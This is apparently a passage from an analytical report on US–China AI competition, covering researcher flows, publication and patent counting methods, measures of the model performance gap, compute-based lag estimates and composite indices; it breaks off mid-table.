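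Research on DeepSeek's staff appears to show a much larger return to China. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traces the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers through their whole careers rather than at a single point in time. Eighty had worked or studied at an American institution, and most of those are now in China. Of all the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

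This is consistent with the finding that 87 of 100 stayed, because the two studies selected people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and looked for those who had left. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so most of those who had been in America had almost inevitably gone back. Their sample can show what returnees contributed to DeepSeek, but not how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to return.

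The DeepSeek data give stronger evidence about training inside China. Johnston and Zegart could trace the affiliations of 271 DeepSeek authors, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 85 authors had no known history, so the true share lies between 41% and 65%. Even at the low end, a large part of the team behind one of China's best laboratories had never worked or studied abroad, so keeping Chinese students out of American universities would not have stopped DeepSeek from hiring them.

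The most widely quoted figure on flows comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, described the flow as slowing to a trickle. But the accompanying AI Index chart plots net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. If 1,000 people arrive in a year and 700 leave, the net flow is 300. If 1,000 still arrive but 970 leave, it is 30, a fall of 90% with no change in arrivals. The 89% fall could reflect fewer arrivals, more departures or both.

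The choice of starting year also affects how the decline looks. American net flow, as a twelve-month average, peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% refers to the same series, the 2017 level was about 236, so the flow rose before it fell. The latest value may also be too low, because a move often becomes visible only when the person next publishes.

Even so, the United States was still gaining slightly more people than it was losing in 2025. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* called this the "break even" point. It adds that Zeki's data cover about 800,000 people in 115 countries but not China. The sharp fall is a warning about America's general appeal to foreign researchers, but it is poor evidence about movement between the United States and China, the two countries in most race claims.

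### A tracker to disregard

An unsigned web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled "Version 3.0", contradicts almost everything above. It puts 72% of China-educated researchers in the United States and only 11% in China, whereas Ma and Yang found 69% in China. The page is easy to confuse with their study, which is the third edition of MacroPolo's series.

The page sits on a web domain where MacroPolo's staff had posted a notice that they were closing and would publish no new work there. The notice was still up in December 2025. The page also describes its sample inconsistently. In one place, the 4,622 researchers are authors from NeurIPS 2024 alone, as they are on the site's method page, *AI Research Talent Data*. In another, they come from three conferences with more than 9,000 papers between them. Neither version is plausible as the full count of authors the page claims to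 give, since NeurIPS 2022 had 9,617 authors on fewer than 2,700 papers.

Two of the page's numbers match figures in MacroPolo's 2019 edition. The page gives American institutions 59% of elite researchers, the same share as in that edition. It also gives 11% as the proportion of Chinese graduates who stay in China, but in the 2019 edition 11% was China's share of all researchers. Whoever wrote the page may have relabelled old results. In June 2026 The Indian Express' *AI race is a talent race* reported the figures as MacroPolo's latest and quoted a policy adviser who drew conclusions from them about American visas. The figures can't reliably test a race claim until somebody publishes the underlying data.

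### Talent policies and the flows

Both governments have announced policies that could change where researchers work. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. On 1 October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without an employer's invitation. Neither policy can explain the shift in Ma and Yang's data, because researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May 2025, and most of the change in where Chinese graduates work must have happened even earlier.

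The H-1B payment also affects fewer people than its size suggests. The US immigration service later explained that it generally does not apply to people already in the country who switch from another status, such as a student visa. Chinese AI researchers have typically come to America for a doctorate, and about 90% of them have stayed long term, so most would avoid the payment. It could still lead students to study elsewhere if they expect American employers to become less willing to hire foreigners.

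The K visa is aimed at foreigners, who make up very little of China's AI research workforce. According to Hindustan Times, 97% of the traced authors working in China took their first degrees there, leaving about 125 who took theirs elsewhere. If the visa doubled that number, China's share of all traced authors would rise by only about one percentage point. The proportion of Chinese graduates who stay in China has a far larger effect on that share, and the visa does not change it.

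Older restrictions are more plausible causes. In 2020 the United States barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) ("China overtakes the US in employing top AI researchers") reports that China has since adopted rules that can stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break export controls and endanger its industrial or technological security. Ma also points to the growth of companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and told an interviewer that pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. He and Yang think that visa barriers and better jobs at home probably both keep graduates in China, but their data cannot separate the two effects.

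South Korean and Indian graduates do not face American restrictions like those on Chinese students. About retention, the two countries differ widely: 77% of South Korean-trained authors work in South Korea, but only 10% of Indian-trained authors work in India. A country can therefore retain most of its researchers without visa barriers, and good jobs and universities at home may be enough. The barriers may still have kept some Chinese students from leaving.

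The effects of the 2025 policies will appear slowly in conference data. If the new rules discourage a student from starting an American doctorate in 2026, that student might not publish at NeurIPS until 2028 or later. Counts of new Chinese doctoral students at American universities would show a change in arrivals sooner, and would separate it from departures of researchers already there.

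## Shares of AI publications, citations and patents

Analysts compare countries by how many AI papers they publish, how often other papers cite that work, and how many AI patents their inventors receive. These counts go back decades and are easy to produce, so they appear in many claims about who is ahead. China leads on most of them, but the size of its lead depends on counting choices that press reports rarely mention.

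### The figures for 2024

The most widely quoted shares come from Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026, whose latest data on papers and patents are for 2024.

| Share of the world total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |

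Some press reports got these figures wrong. China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* gave the American share of papers as 7.6%, which was India's share and slightly larger than America's. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put China at 23.2% of papers and 69.7% of patents, which are the 2023 figures from the index's previous edition.

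The one-year fall of more than five points in China's share of papers between the two editions is more likely due to a change in the records than to a real decline. Stanford HAI takes its papers from OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, and could not identify a country for 39.3% of those from 2024. That proportion had risen sharply, probably because the database held less information about where authors worked. The unidentified papers still count towards the total, so every country's share falls when there are more of them.

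Without the unidentified papers, China has 29.2% of the 2024 total and the United States 12.0%. This assumes that the unidentified papers are distributed across countries in the same way as the rest, which may be wrong. Missing information would also help explain why the American share of papers fell by about 3 points in 2024 while the American share of citations fell by only 0.4.

### Whole and fractional counting

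*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) also uses OpenAlex but reports much higher shares for China, 33.1% in 2024 and 35.9% in 2025. Its shares for the United States are about 11.2% and 12.0%. The 2025 figures are provisional because papers can take months to enter the database. OpenAlex records an institution for only about half of all AI papers, and Hung's shares cover only that half. Leaving out the other papers accounts for most of the gap between his 2024 figure for China and Stanford HAI's.

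Some of the remaining gap may come from how the two sources share out credit for joint papers. Take a paper with three authors in China and one in the United States. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, which gives each country one full paper. Hung uses fractional counting, which gives China three-quarters of a paper and the United States one quarter. With enough joint papers, this choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented set of 100 papers:

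| Authors | Papers | China, whole | US, whole | China, fractional | US, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in China | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All in the United States | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Three in China, one in the United States | 30 | 30 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 70 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

The United States leads by 70 to 60 under whole counting, and China leads by 52.5 to 47.5 under fractional counting. Both methods are valid. Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting estimates how much of the work its researchers did, assuming all authors contributed equally.

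America's narrow lead among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 could depend on counting rules. Stanford HAI's chart gives the ten leading countries and territories 155 credits for those 100 papers, so many of the papers must have authors in more than one place. China could move ahead under fractional counting, or if Hong Kong were counted as part of China, as MacroPolo did. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the 100 papers. If at least six of those 15 have no author in mainland China, adding them would give China more of the top 100 than the United States.

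### Which papers count

Studies define AI papers differently. Hung follows the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which includes a paper only if OpenAlex tags it as artificial intelligence or machine learning, so a computer vision paper with neither tag is excluded. Stanford HAI uses a program that sorts computer science papers by topic and classifies 41% of them as AI, about 258,000 papers in 2024.

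Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched for 64 terms. Their search for "transfer learning", a way of reusing a trained model for a new task, also found psychology papers. Another of the terms, "logistic regression", is a statistical method that researchers use in many fields. The researchers, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, did not remove such papers by hand, in case their choices introduced a new bias.

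The choice of database matters just as much. Ish and colleagues found 4,365 English-language papers on machine learning from China in Scopus, a commercial database. The same search in Chinese on CNKI, a Chinese database, returned 10,733. Stanford HAI also counts only papers in English, so both its count and the Scopus search understate how much Chinese researchers publish. An English-only count is still a reasonable measure of what they contribute to the literature that researchers elsewhere can read.

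Analysts who care more about quality than volume often count only the most-cited papers, such as the top 1%, but the result depends on the cut-off. Hung counted the top quarter, adjusted for each paper's age. Among the 11 countries and the European Union that he compared, China had about 48% of these papers and the United States 13 to 14%. Stanford HAI counted only the top 100 papers, or 0.04%, and found the United States slightly ahead. The top 1%, about 2,600 papers, falls between these cut-offs, so China's lead at that level could be large or nonexistent.

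The American lead of five papers in the 2024 top 100 is small, and the list will change as researchers cite more of that year's work. The trend since 2021 is firmer than the gap in a single year. The American number fell every year, from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's stayed at 33 or 34 until 2023 and rose to 41 in 2024.

### Before and after China's 2017 plan

If China's 2017 AI plan had transformed Chinese research, publications should have grown faster afterward. Ish and colleagues counted papers up to 2018 and found that output in both countries had grown by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades.

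Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a line fitted to the logarithm of each country's yearly total shows how fast its output grew. The American line has a slope of 0.105, or growth of about 11% a year, which doubles output every six or seven years. China's output grew about 34% a year (a slope of 0.294) until 2008–09, then slowed to about 7.5% a year (0.073) when it matched America's. By this count, China had caught up in volume and its rapid growth had ended eight years before the plan.

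Ish and colleagues found no clear sign that the two research communities had begun to compete. However, their data cover only one full year after China's 2017 plan, and much of the research published in 2018 would have begun before it. The data can show that China's rise started long before 2017, but not whether the plan later sped it up.

Hung's series runs to 2025 and shows a less steady rise:

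| Share of AI papers, fractional counting | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |

China's share peaked in 2009, fell until 2016 and then began to rise, a year before the 2017 plan. The largest recent jump was in 2022, from 23.7% to 29.2%. Some of that jump may not be real, because OpenAlex replaced an older Microsoft database at about that time. Hung found that China's trend changed most in 2012. His test allows only one such year for each country, so it cannot rule out a smaller change after 2017.

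The plan may have contributed to the growth since then, but so may the worldwide boom in AI and the money companies put into it. A better test would compare the growth in China's share of AI research with the growth in its share of fields the plan did not favour. If its share grew just as fast in those fields, the plan would be a poor explanation for the growth in AI.

### Whether one country's research follows the other's

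Publication data cover enough years for a crude version of the reaction test, unlike data on military AI budgets. Hung tested whether one country's past share of papers helps predict another's future share, using 12 pairings of China, the United States, the European Union and India. America's past share did help predict China's, and chance alone would produce a result this strong 1.7% of the time. But 12 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce 0.6 false positives on average, and the result fails the stricter threshold that allows for this. China's past share did not reliably predict America's. Shares must also add up to 100%, so one country's gain is automatically a loss for others, whether or not anyone reacted.

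The choice of topics gives a better idea of how the two research communities influenced each other. Ish and colleagues measured the lag between the two countries for each search term. For example, American researchers published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, and Chinese researchers first published that many in a year six years later, in 1993. Ish and colleagues also compared the mix of topics in each year. Both countries turned sharply towards neural networks around 1990. In the 2000s, the Chinese mix looked more like the American mix of the 1990s than the American mix of the same year, and after 2010 the two became much more alike.

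This pattern fits two communities that read each other's work and follow the same technical advances, with China behind at first. It gives little support to the idea that government rivalry set the direction of research. However, it cannot show what happened after 2018, when relations between the two governments worsened.

### Citations at home and abroad

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country, so citations are a poor measure of international influence unless analysts adjust for this. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) cites a study by NISTEP, a Japanese government institute, of the 10% most-cited papers in all sciences. In this group, 62% of citations to China's papers came from within China, compared with a domestic share of 24% for American papers. When NISTEP left out domestic citations, China fell from second to fourth place for influence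 in leading journals, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

China's high domestic citation rate is partly a result of how much it publishes. If researchers paid no attention to nationality, a country that writes a third of the world's papers would get about a third of its citations from home, and a country that writes an eighth would get about an eighth. The gap between 62% and 24% therefore overstates the difference in national preference.

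A strong preference for citing domestic work does not necessarily mean a country's research is weak. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) reports that Chinese researchers' preference for citing Chinese papers rose sharply after 2010. But across countries, a rise in this preference was associated with stronger national science, judged by the journals in which researchers published. Researchers in a country with many good laboratories have more domestic work worth citing.

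Foreign citations are the better test of influence abroad, and the United States still leads by that measure. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that other countries cite American papers more, and Chinese papers less, than each country's output would predict, although the bias against Chinese work has weakened. Chinese researchers also cite American papers far more readily than Americans cite Chinese ones.

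These three works cover science as a whole, and the pattern in AI may be different. They still give a reason for caution about Hung's finding that China has a larger share of highly cited AI papers than of all AI papers, since his count includes domestic citations. He treats citations as a measure of influence, not quality. His average citation figures, which reach about 38 per Chinese paper in 2025 against 15 per American paper, need particular care. If these averages are for papers published that year, 38 is implausibly high for papers at most a year old.

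### Patents

China's lead is largest in patents. China received about 98,000 AI patents in 2024 and the United States about 16,000. In 2015, the United States had 42.8% of AI patents and China had less than 20%. A patent shows that an examiner accepted an invention as new, but not that anyone uses it. Critics argue that Chinese subsidies and official targets have encouraged universities and companies to patent inventions of little value.

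Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, estimated the value of patents by measuring how a company's share price moved around the date it received one. In both countries, investors reacted more strongly to AI patents than to others, which is hard to explain if the Chinese ones were worthless. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, partly because American companies and their markets are larger. This test covers only publicly traded companies, so Fang and colleagues used citations to study other patent holders. They found that private Chinese firms cited patents from universities and state-owned companies more than those from other private firms, which is some evidence that the university and state-owned company patents contain useful knowledge.

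Defining AI causes even more trouble with patents than with papers. The US Patent and Trademark Office trained a program to identify AI patents. Fang and colleagues report that only 40.5% of the patents it labelled as AI really were, and that it found only 37.5% of the true AI patents. If there were 1,000 real AI patents, such a program would find 375 of them and wrongly label about 550 others as AI. The total of about 925 would be close to the true number, although most of the patents in it would be the wrong ones. An analyst could therefore get a reasonable national total and still be badly wrong about which companies or technologies lead.

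Fang and colleagues trained a program to identify AI patents. They say that 97% of the patents it labels as AI are correct, and that it finds 91% of all AI patents. They tested it on patents that officials had already sorted into clear examples of AI and non-AI, so it may do worse on borderline cases. It identified about 877,000 AI patents granted in the United States between 1976 and 2023, an average of more than 18,000 a year. That average is higher than Stanford HAI's count for 2024, even though it includes decades when patenting was much less common, so Fang and colleagues must be using a much broader definition. They found about 652,000 AI patents in China between 2010 and 2023, and agree that China now receives more each year than the United States.

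They also assign patents to the country whose office granted them, so their "American patents" are not all American inventions. Samsung, a Korean company, and Canon and Sony, both Japanese, are among the largest holders of AI patents in the American data.

American AI patents seem to have more influence, since they receive 51.9% of all AI patent citations. Comparing this with the American share of patents granted in 2024, which was 12.1%, exaggerates that influence. The citations cover patents from 2010 to 2024, including years when the American share was far larger, and older patents have had more time to collect citations. A fairer comparison is the proportion of patents still uncited ten years after publication, because it compares patents of the same age. That proportion is 19% for American patents and 44% for Chinese ones.

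Stanford HAI and Fang and colleagues disagree about who learns from whom. Stanford HAI writes that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese inventors rely more on American patents than the reverse. They calculated how often Chinese patents cite American ones relative to Chinese ones, after dividing each number by the stock of patents available to cite:

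(Chinese citations of US patents ÷ US patents available) ÷ (Chinese citations of Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available)

A result of 1 would mean that Chinese inventors had no national preference. They made the same calculation for American inventors.

Both statements could be true if American patents cite more earlier work, as they usually do because American law requires applicants to disclose the relevant earlier work they know about. Suppose each American patent makes 20 citations, two of them to Chinese patents, and each Chinese patent makes four, one of them to an American patent. With equal numbers of patents, there would be twice as many American citations of Chinese patents as the reverse. But a quarter of Chinese citations would be to American patents, and only a tenth of American citations would be to Chinese patents. The method that Fang and colleagues used is better for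 a claim about dependence because the length of reference lists does not distort it.

They also found that Chinese AI patents cite American work more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less heavily than other American patents do. Citations between the two countries had generally increased in both directions since 2005, so inventors in each country were still building on the other's work in 2023.

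### Research that companies keep to themselves

Publications have become a weaker guide to a country's AI capability because the companies that build most of the leading models now publish less about them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. The number of company papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

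Secrecy probably lowers the American count more than the Chinese one. Companies write about a quarter of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones, and most of the best-known closed models are American. Hung also cites research showing that highly cited AI researchers are especially likely to move from universities to companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex.

One reply is that China's openness is an advantage. When a Chinese laboratory publishes its methods and lets anyone download its models, outsiders find faults, suggest improvements and build products on its work. Openness may also help it recruit researchers who want credit for their discoveries. If many developers adopt its methods, Chinese tools could become the standard.

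This argument has some merit, but American companies can read Chinese papers too, and they have more compute to apply what they learn. Openness can therefore increase China's influence without giving it a lead in capability. If openness is increasing that influence, foreign researchers should be citing Chinese work more. Evidence from science as a whole suggests that they are, from a low starting point. Showing whether open publication by companies such as DeepSeek has sped this up would require a similar study of AI papers since 2023.

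### Race claims that publication data can test

Publication data are good evidence for claims about scientific capacity. Scopus and OpenAlex both show, under whole and fractional counting, that China has a very large community of AI researchers whose work others use. The data also support claims about trends over the past decade. The American share of the most-cited papers has fallen, China's share of all papers has risen, and India has overtaken the United States on some counts. American output may still have grown, because the total number of AI papers more than doubled between 2013 and 2024.

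Shares of publications, citations and patents cannot show who has the best models. A laboratory could make a decisive advance without publishing it, and a thousand papers could make small improvements to methods that the leading laboratories have already abandoned. Hung suggests that publications may be an early sign of technological strength, but says his study does not examine the link between publication shares and strategic or geopolitical capability. Ish and colleagues wrote that nobody had a rigorous, quantitative account of what science contributes to competition between nations.

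Publication counts are even weaker evidence for claims about military capability. Armed forces keep much of their most important research secret, and a published method for recognising objects in photographs is available to every country's weapons designers. How much a country gains from that method depends on whether its armed forces buy systems that use it, test them and train people to operate them, which paper counts do not measure.

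## Whether spending, compute, talent and papers predict model performance

Money, chips, researchers and papers matter to AI race claims because people expect them to produce better AI. Testing that expectation requires a measure of how good each country's models are. The most widely quoted measure comes from Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

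### What a 2.7% gap means

Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, was rated 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from ByteDance, was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI divided the 39-point difference by the lower rating.

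This percentage means very little, because the rating scale has no true zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any model's chance of winning, and the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would grow to 8.4%. Only the difference in points matters, and the standard rating formula converts it into a win rate:

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−difference/400</sup>)

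With a difference of 39 points, users would prefer the American model in 55.6% of comparisons. In February 2025, the leading American model had a win rate of 50.7% against DeepSeek's R1, which was five points behind. The Next Web described the 2026 gap as "less than three percentage points", which is a different quantity from the 39-point difference and doesn't match the win rate either.

Votes on Arena are also a limited measure of capability. Many users ask questions that both models can answer well, so their votes may depend on style, while harder tasks might separate the models clearly. Stanford HAI cites research arguing that companies can test several versions of a model on the site before choosing which one to list. If a company tested ten equally good versions and each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest-rated one would be rated about 15 points too high, which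 is more than a third of the gap between the two countries.

Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed" and that they have swapped places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. But on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

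### The lag in months

Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. In its own tests in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models at the time, was about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The company compared V4 with American models such as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Both CAISI and DeepSeek could have reasons to skew their estimates, since CAISI belongs to a government that says it is in a race and DeepSeek has a product to sell. The estimates could also differ because the two used different tests. Errors in the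 tests add to the uncertainty. Stanford HAI reports a review that found invalid questions in nine popular benchmarks, ranging from 2% of the questions in one to 42% in another.

How a lag is defined matters too, because companies release models every few weeks or months and two models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, describes three ways to measure it. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January and 156 in July, and a Chinese model scores 153 in October. The lag is three months counting from the July model, which is slightly better, and nine counting from the January model, which is slightly worse. A line fitted to the American models passes 153 in April, which gives six months. The blogger prefers fitted lines, and they are probably the best choice, although in this example no model scoring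 153 was available in April.

A gap in ECI points also doesn't convert neatly into a lag in months. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 8 points should correspond to a lag of about seven months. But when Epoch AI compared open models, which anyone may download, with the best closed ones in 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of only four months. This can happen when the leading models have just improved sharply, because followers are then many points behind a level that was reached only a few months ago.

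That comparison of open and closed models doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States, though commentators often use it that way. In August 2024 Meta, an American company, had the best open model on Arena, only 7 points behind the best closed one. In March 2026 the best open model was Chinese, but it trailed the leader by 49 points, while another Chinese model, ByteDance's, trailed by 39.

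The evidence since March doesn't show whether the lag is growing. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks it may be, because American companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, and cites large gains in the two American models announced that April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch's long-run average of seven, and the two organisations use different tests, so the extra month is not evidence of a trend. The increase in the number of strong Chinese companies is clearer. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, but noted that more Chinese developers were reaching the same level. By the following April, models from Moonshot and Zhipu were performing about as well as DeepSeek V4 on most public benchmarks.

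### Why a large advantage buys a short lead

Private investors put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025, yet American models lead by only months. The ratio leaves out some money, such as companies' own capital spending, and compute has diminishing returns. Together, these explain much of the mismatch, which The Next Web presents as a puzzle.

Researchers have found that a model's performance tends to improve by a similar amount each time its training compute is multiplied by the same factor. In a simplified form:

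score = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(training compute)

Suppose b is 10 points and a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP scores 150. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would score 160, and reaching 170 would take 10<sup>27</sup>. The second 10-point gain would take ten times as much compute as the first.

This relationship makes it possible to estimate the lag that a given advantage in compute should produce. Better training methods also let developers get more out of each chip, so researchers often speak of effective compute, which counts a threefold gain in efficiency as if it were three times as much hardware. If both countries use the same methods and devote the same share of their compute to their best model, the follower reaches the leader's current level after:

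lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

The table applies this formula to three ratios and three growth rates. The growth rates are illustrative, but a fivefold yearly increase in training compute and a threefold improvement in methods are roughly what researchers have estimated for recent years.

| American advantage | Effective compute grows 5 times a year | 15 times a year | 30 times a year |
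|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 (compute, including what Chinese companies rent abroad) | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 7 to 1 (compute in Chinese hands) | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 23 to 1 (if private investment were all that paid for compute) | 23 months | 14 months | 11 months |

The measured lag of seven or eight months is close to the middle column's figures for the two compute ratios. This is weak evidence that compute matters, because a different growth rate would predict a different lag and the formula ignores how each country divides its compute between training, experiments and serving users. The table is more useful for showing how little a bigger compute advantage adds to the lag. At a growth rate of 15 times a year, doubling the American lead in compute would add only about three months.

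### DeepSeek's training cost

People who argue that money no longer matters much most often cite DeepSeek's claimed training cost. In its technical report on the V3 model, published in December 2024, the company said the final training run had used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this left out earlier research and experiments, but many commentators repeated the figure as the cost of building the model, or even the company.

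SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times DeepSeek's figure for the V3 training run, and that running them would cost hundreds of millions more. DeepSeek's figure is what it would have cost to rent the chips for that one run, although it already had them. SemiAnalysis counted equipment that would serve for years and that DeepSeek shared with the hedge fund behind it. It thought that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, which could supply 438 million chip-hours a year, so the V3 run would have used less than 1% of a year's supply.

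Neither figure is comparable to the $286 billion of private investment in American AI. A fair comparison would be between developers' final runs or between total spending on each side, but American companies rarely publish the cost of a single run. V3 also cost less partly because it came later. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer that matches a rival's model eight months later needs only about half as much compute. DeepSeek's engineers did improve efficiency, but V3 is better evidence of the cost of matching an existing model than of the cost of being first to reach that level.

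The run was small compared with the largest American ones. At the H800's rated 16-bit speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, 2.788 million GPU-hours gives at most 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the actual total was probably a third of that.

### Comparing companies, years and countries

Comparing companies gives a small test of whether compute predicts performance. In the Arena ratings of March 2026, Google was nine points behind Anthropic, although Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Anthropic rented most of what it used. Meta, also one of the five largest owners, scored 1,335, below DeepSeek (1,424) and Mistral (1,416), a much smaller French company. Stanford HAI attributes Meta's position to a slowdown in its releases. The top four companies all had access to very large numbers of chips, so a lot of compute may be necessary but not sufficient to lead.

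Investment is a weaker predictor of changes over time. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 private AI investment in the United States was about nine times China's, and American developers produced 61 notable models to China's 15. By 2025 the investment ratio had risen to 23, but the American lead in notable models had narrowed to 50 to 30, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026).

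That result is less damaging than it seems, because private investment is not the main source of money in both countries and does not pay off immediately. ByteDance and Alibaba pay for models out of their own revenue, and much of the money raised in 2025 went into chips and buildings that had yet to produce a model. A count of notable models also gives a minor model the same weight as a leading one.

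The United States leads in model performance, as its advantages in investment and compute would predict. China has a larger share of papers and a slight lead among authors at the NeurIPS conference, which would predict a Chinese lead. This does not show that talent and research are unimportant, because a comparison of only two countries cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of America's other advantages, including a concentration of the very best researchers.

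A larger sample would help, but few statistical studies link national inputs to model performance, partly because nearly all frontier models come from two countries. The publication studies by Ish and colleagues and by Hung come closest, but they were not designed to estimate the effect of a national strategy.

A proper test would compare countries that adopted an AI strategy with countries that had not yet done so. Suppose output rises from 100 to 160 over three years in the adopting countries and from 100 to 140 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the strategy is 60 minus 40, or 20. This estimate is valid only if output in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is doubtful, since governments are more likely to write a strategy when they already have a growing AI industry. Most countries with much AI research now have a strategy, so few remain for comparison. Researchers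 would also need to distinguish funded programmes from documents that contain no commitments.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, assume that a nation's power in AI depends on its total compute, and they acknowledge that readers may dispute their assumptions. They drew a diagram of how chips, electricity, water, skilled workers and rivals' actions might affect that power. The diagram helps to show where a shortage could stop growth, for example when a country has chips but too little electricity to run them. They plan to turn it into a simulation, which would show what follows from the assumption but could not test it.

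### Composite indices

To combine these inputs, analysts often use a composite index, a single national score made by weighting and adding many indicators. In the 2024 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, Fattorini and colleagues scored 36 countries on 42 indicators for 2023. The United States came first with 70.06 points, China second with 40.17 and Britain third with 27.21.

The calculation has three steps. Each indicator is rescaled so that the highest country gets 100 and the lowest gets 0:

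rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The method then combines the indicators into eight weighted averages, called pillars, and averages the pillars into the final score. Multiplying an indicator's weight by its pillar's weight gives the most points the indicator can contribute. Data on chip exports were missing for 2023, so the table assumes that their weight was redistributed to the other infrastructure indicators, as the method prescribes.

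| Indicator | Maximum points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Performance of a country's TOP500 supercomputers | 6.3 |
| Number of TOP500 supercomputers | 5.7 |
| Typical internet download speed | 5.1 |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4 |
| AI laws passed | 4.4 |
| Notable AI models produced | 3.7 |
| Private AI investment | 3.6 |

A country earns 4.4 points for having a national AI strategy, whatever is in it, which is more than it could earn by producing more notable models than any other country. Without those points, France would drop from sixth place to roughly level with Singapore in tenth. Because a strategy raises a country's score even if it has no effect on its AI, using the score to show that strategies work would be circular.

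The supercomputer indicators carry over the gaps in the TOP500 list, and other parts of the score are missing data too. China had figures for 83% of the indicators in 2023, and Fattorini and colleagues filled each gap with the median across all countries, which is unlikely to be a good estimate for a country of China's size.

Weights matter most for countries with similar scores. Four senior members of the AI Index team chose the weights separately, and the tool uses the median of their choices. Some weights reflect data quality more than the importance of the subject. The economy pillar has a weight of 8, compared with 10 for research, partly because the team lacked indicators of how widely businesses use AI. Someone could reasonably consider the two pillars equally important and give each a weight of 9. The following invented example uses the tool's four heaviest pillars.

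| Pillar | Default weight | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Economy | 8 | 10 | 35 |
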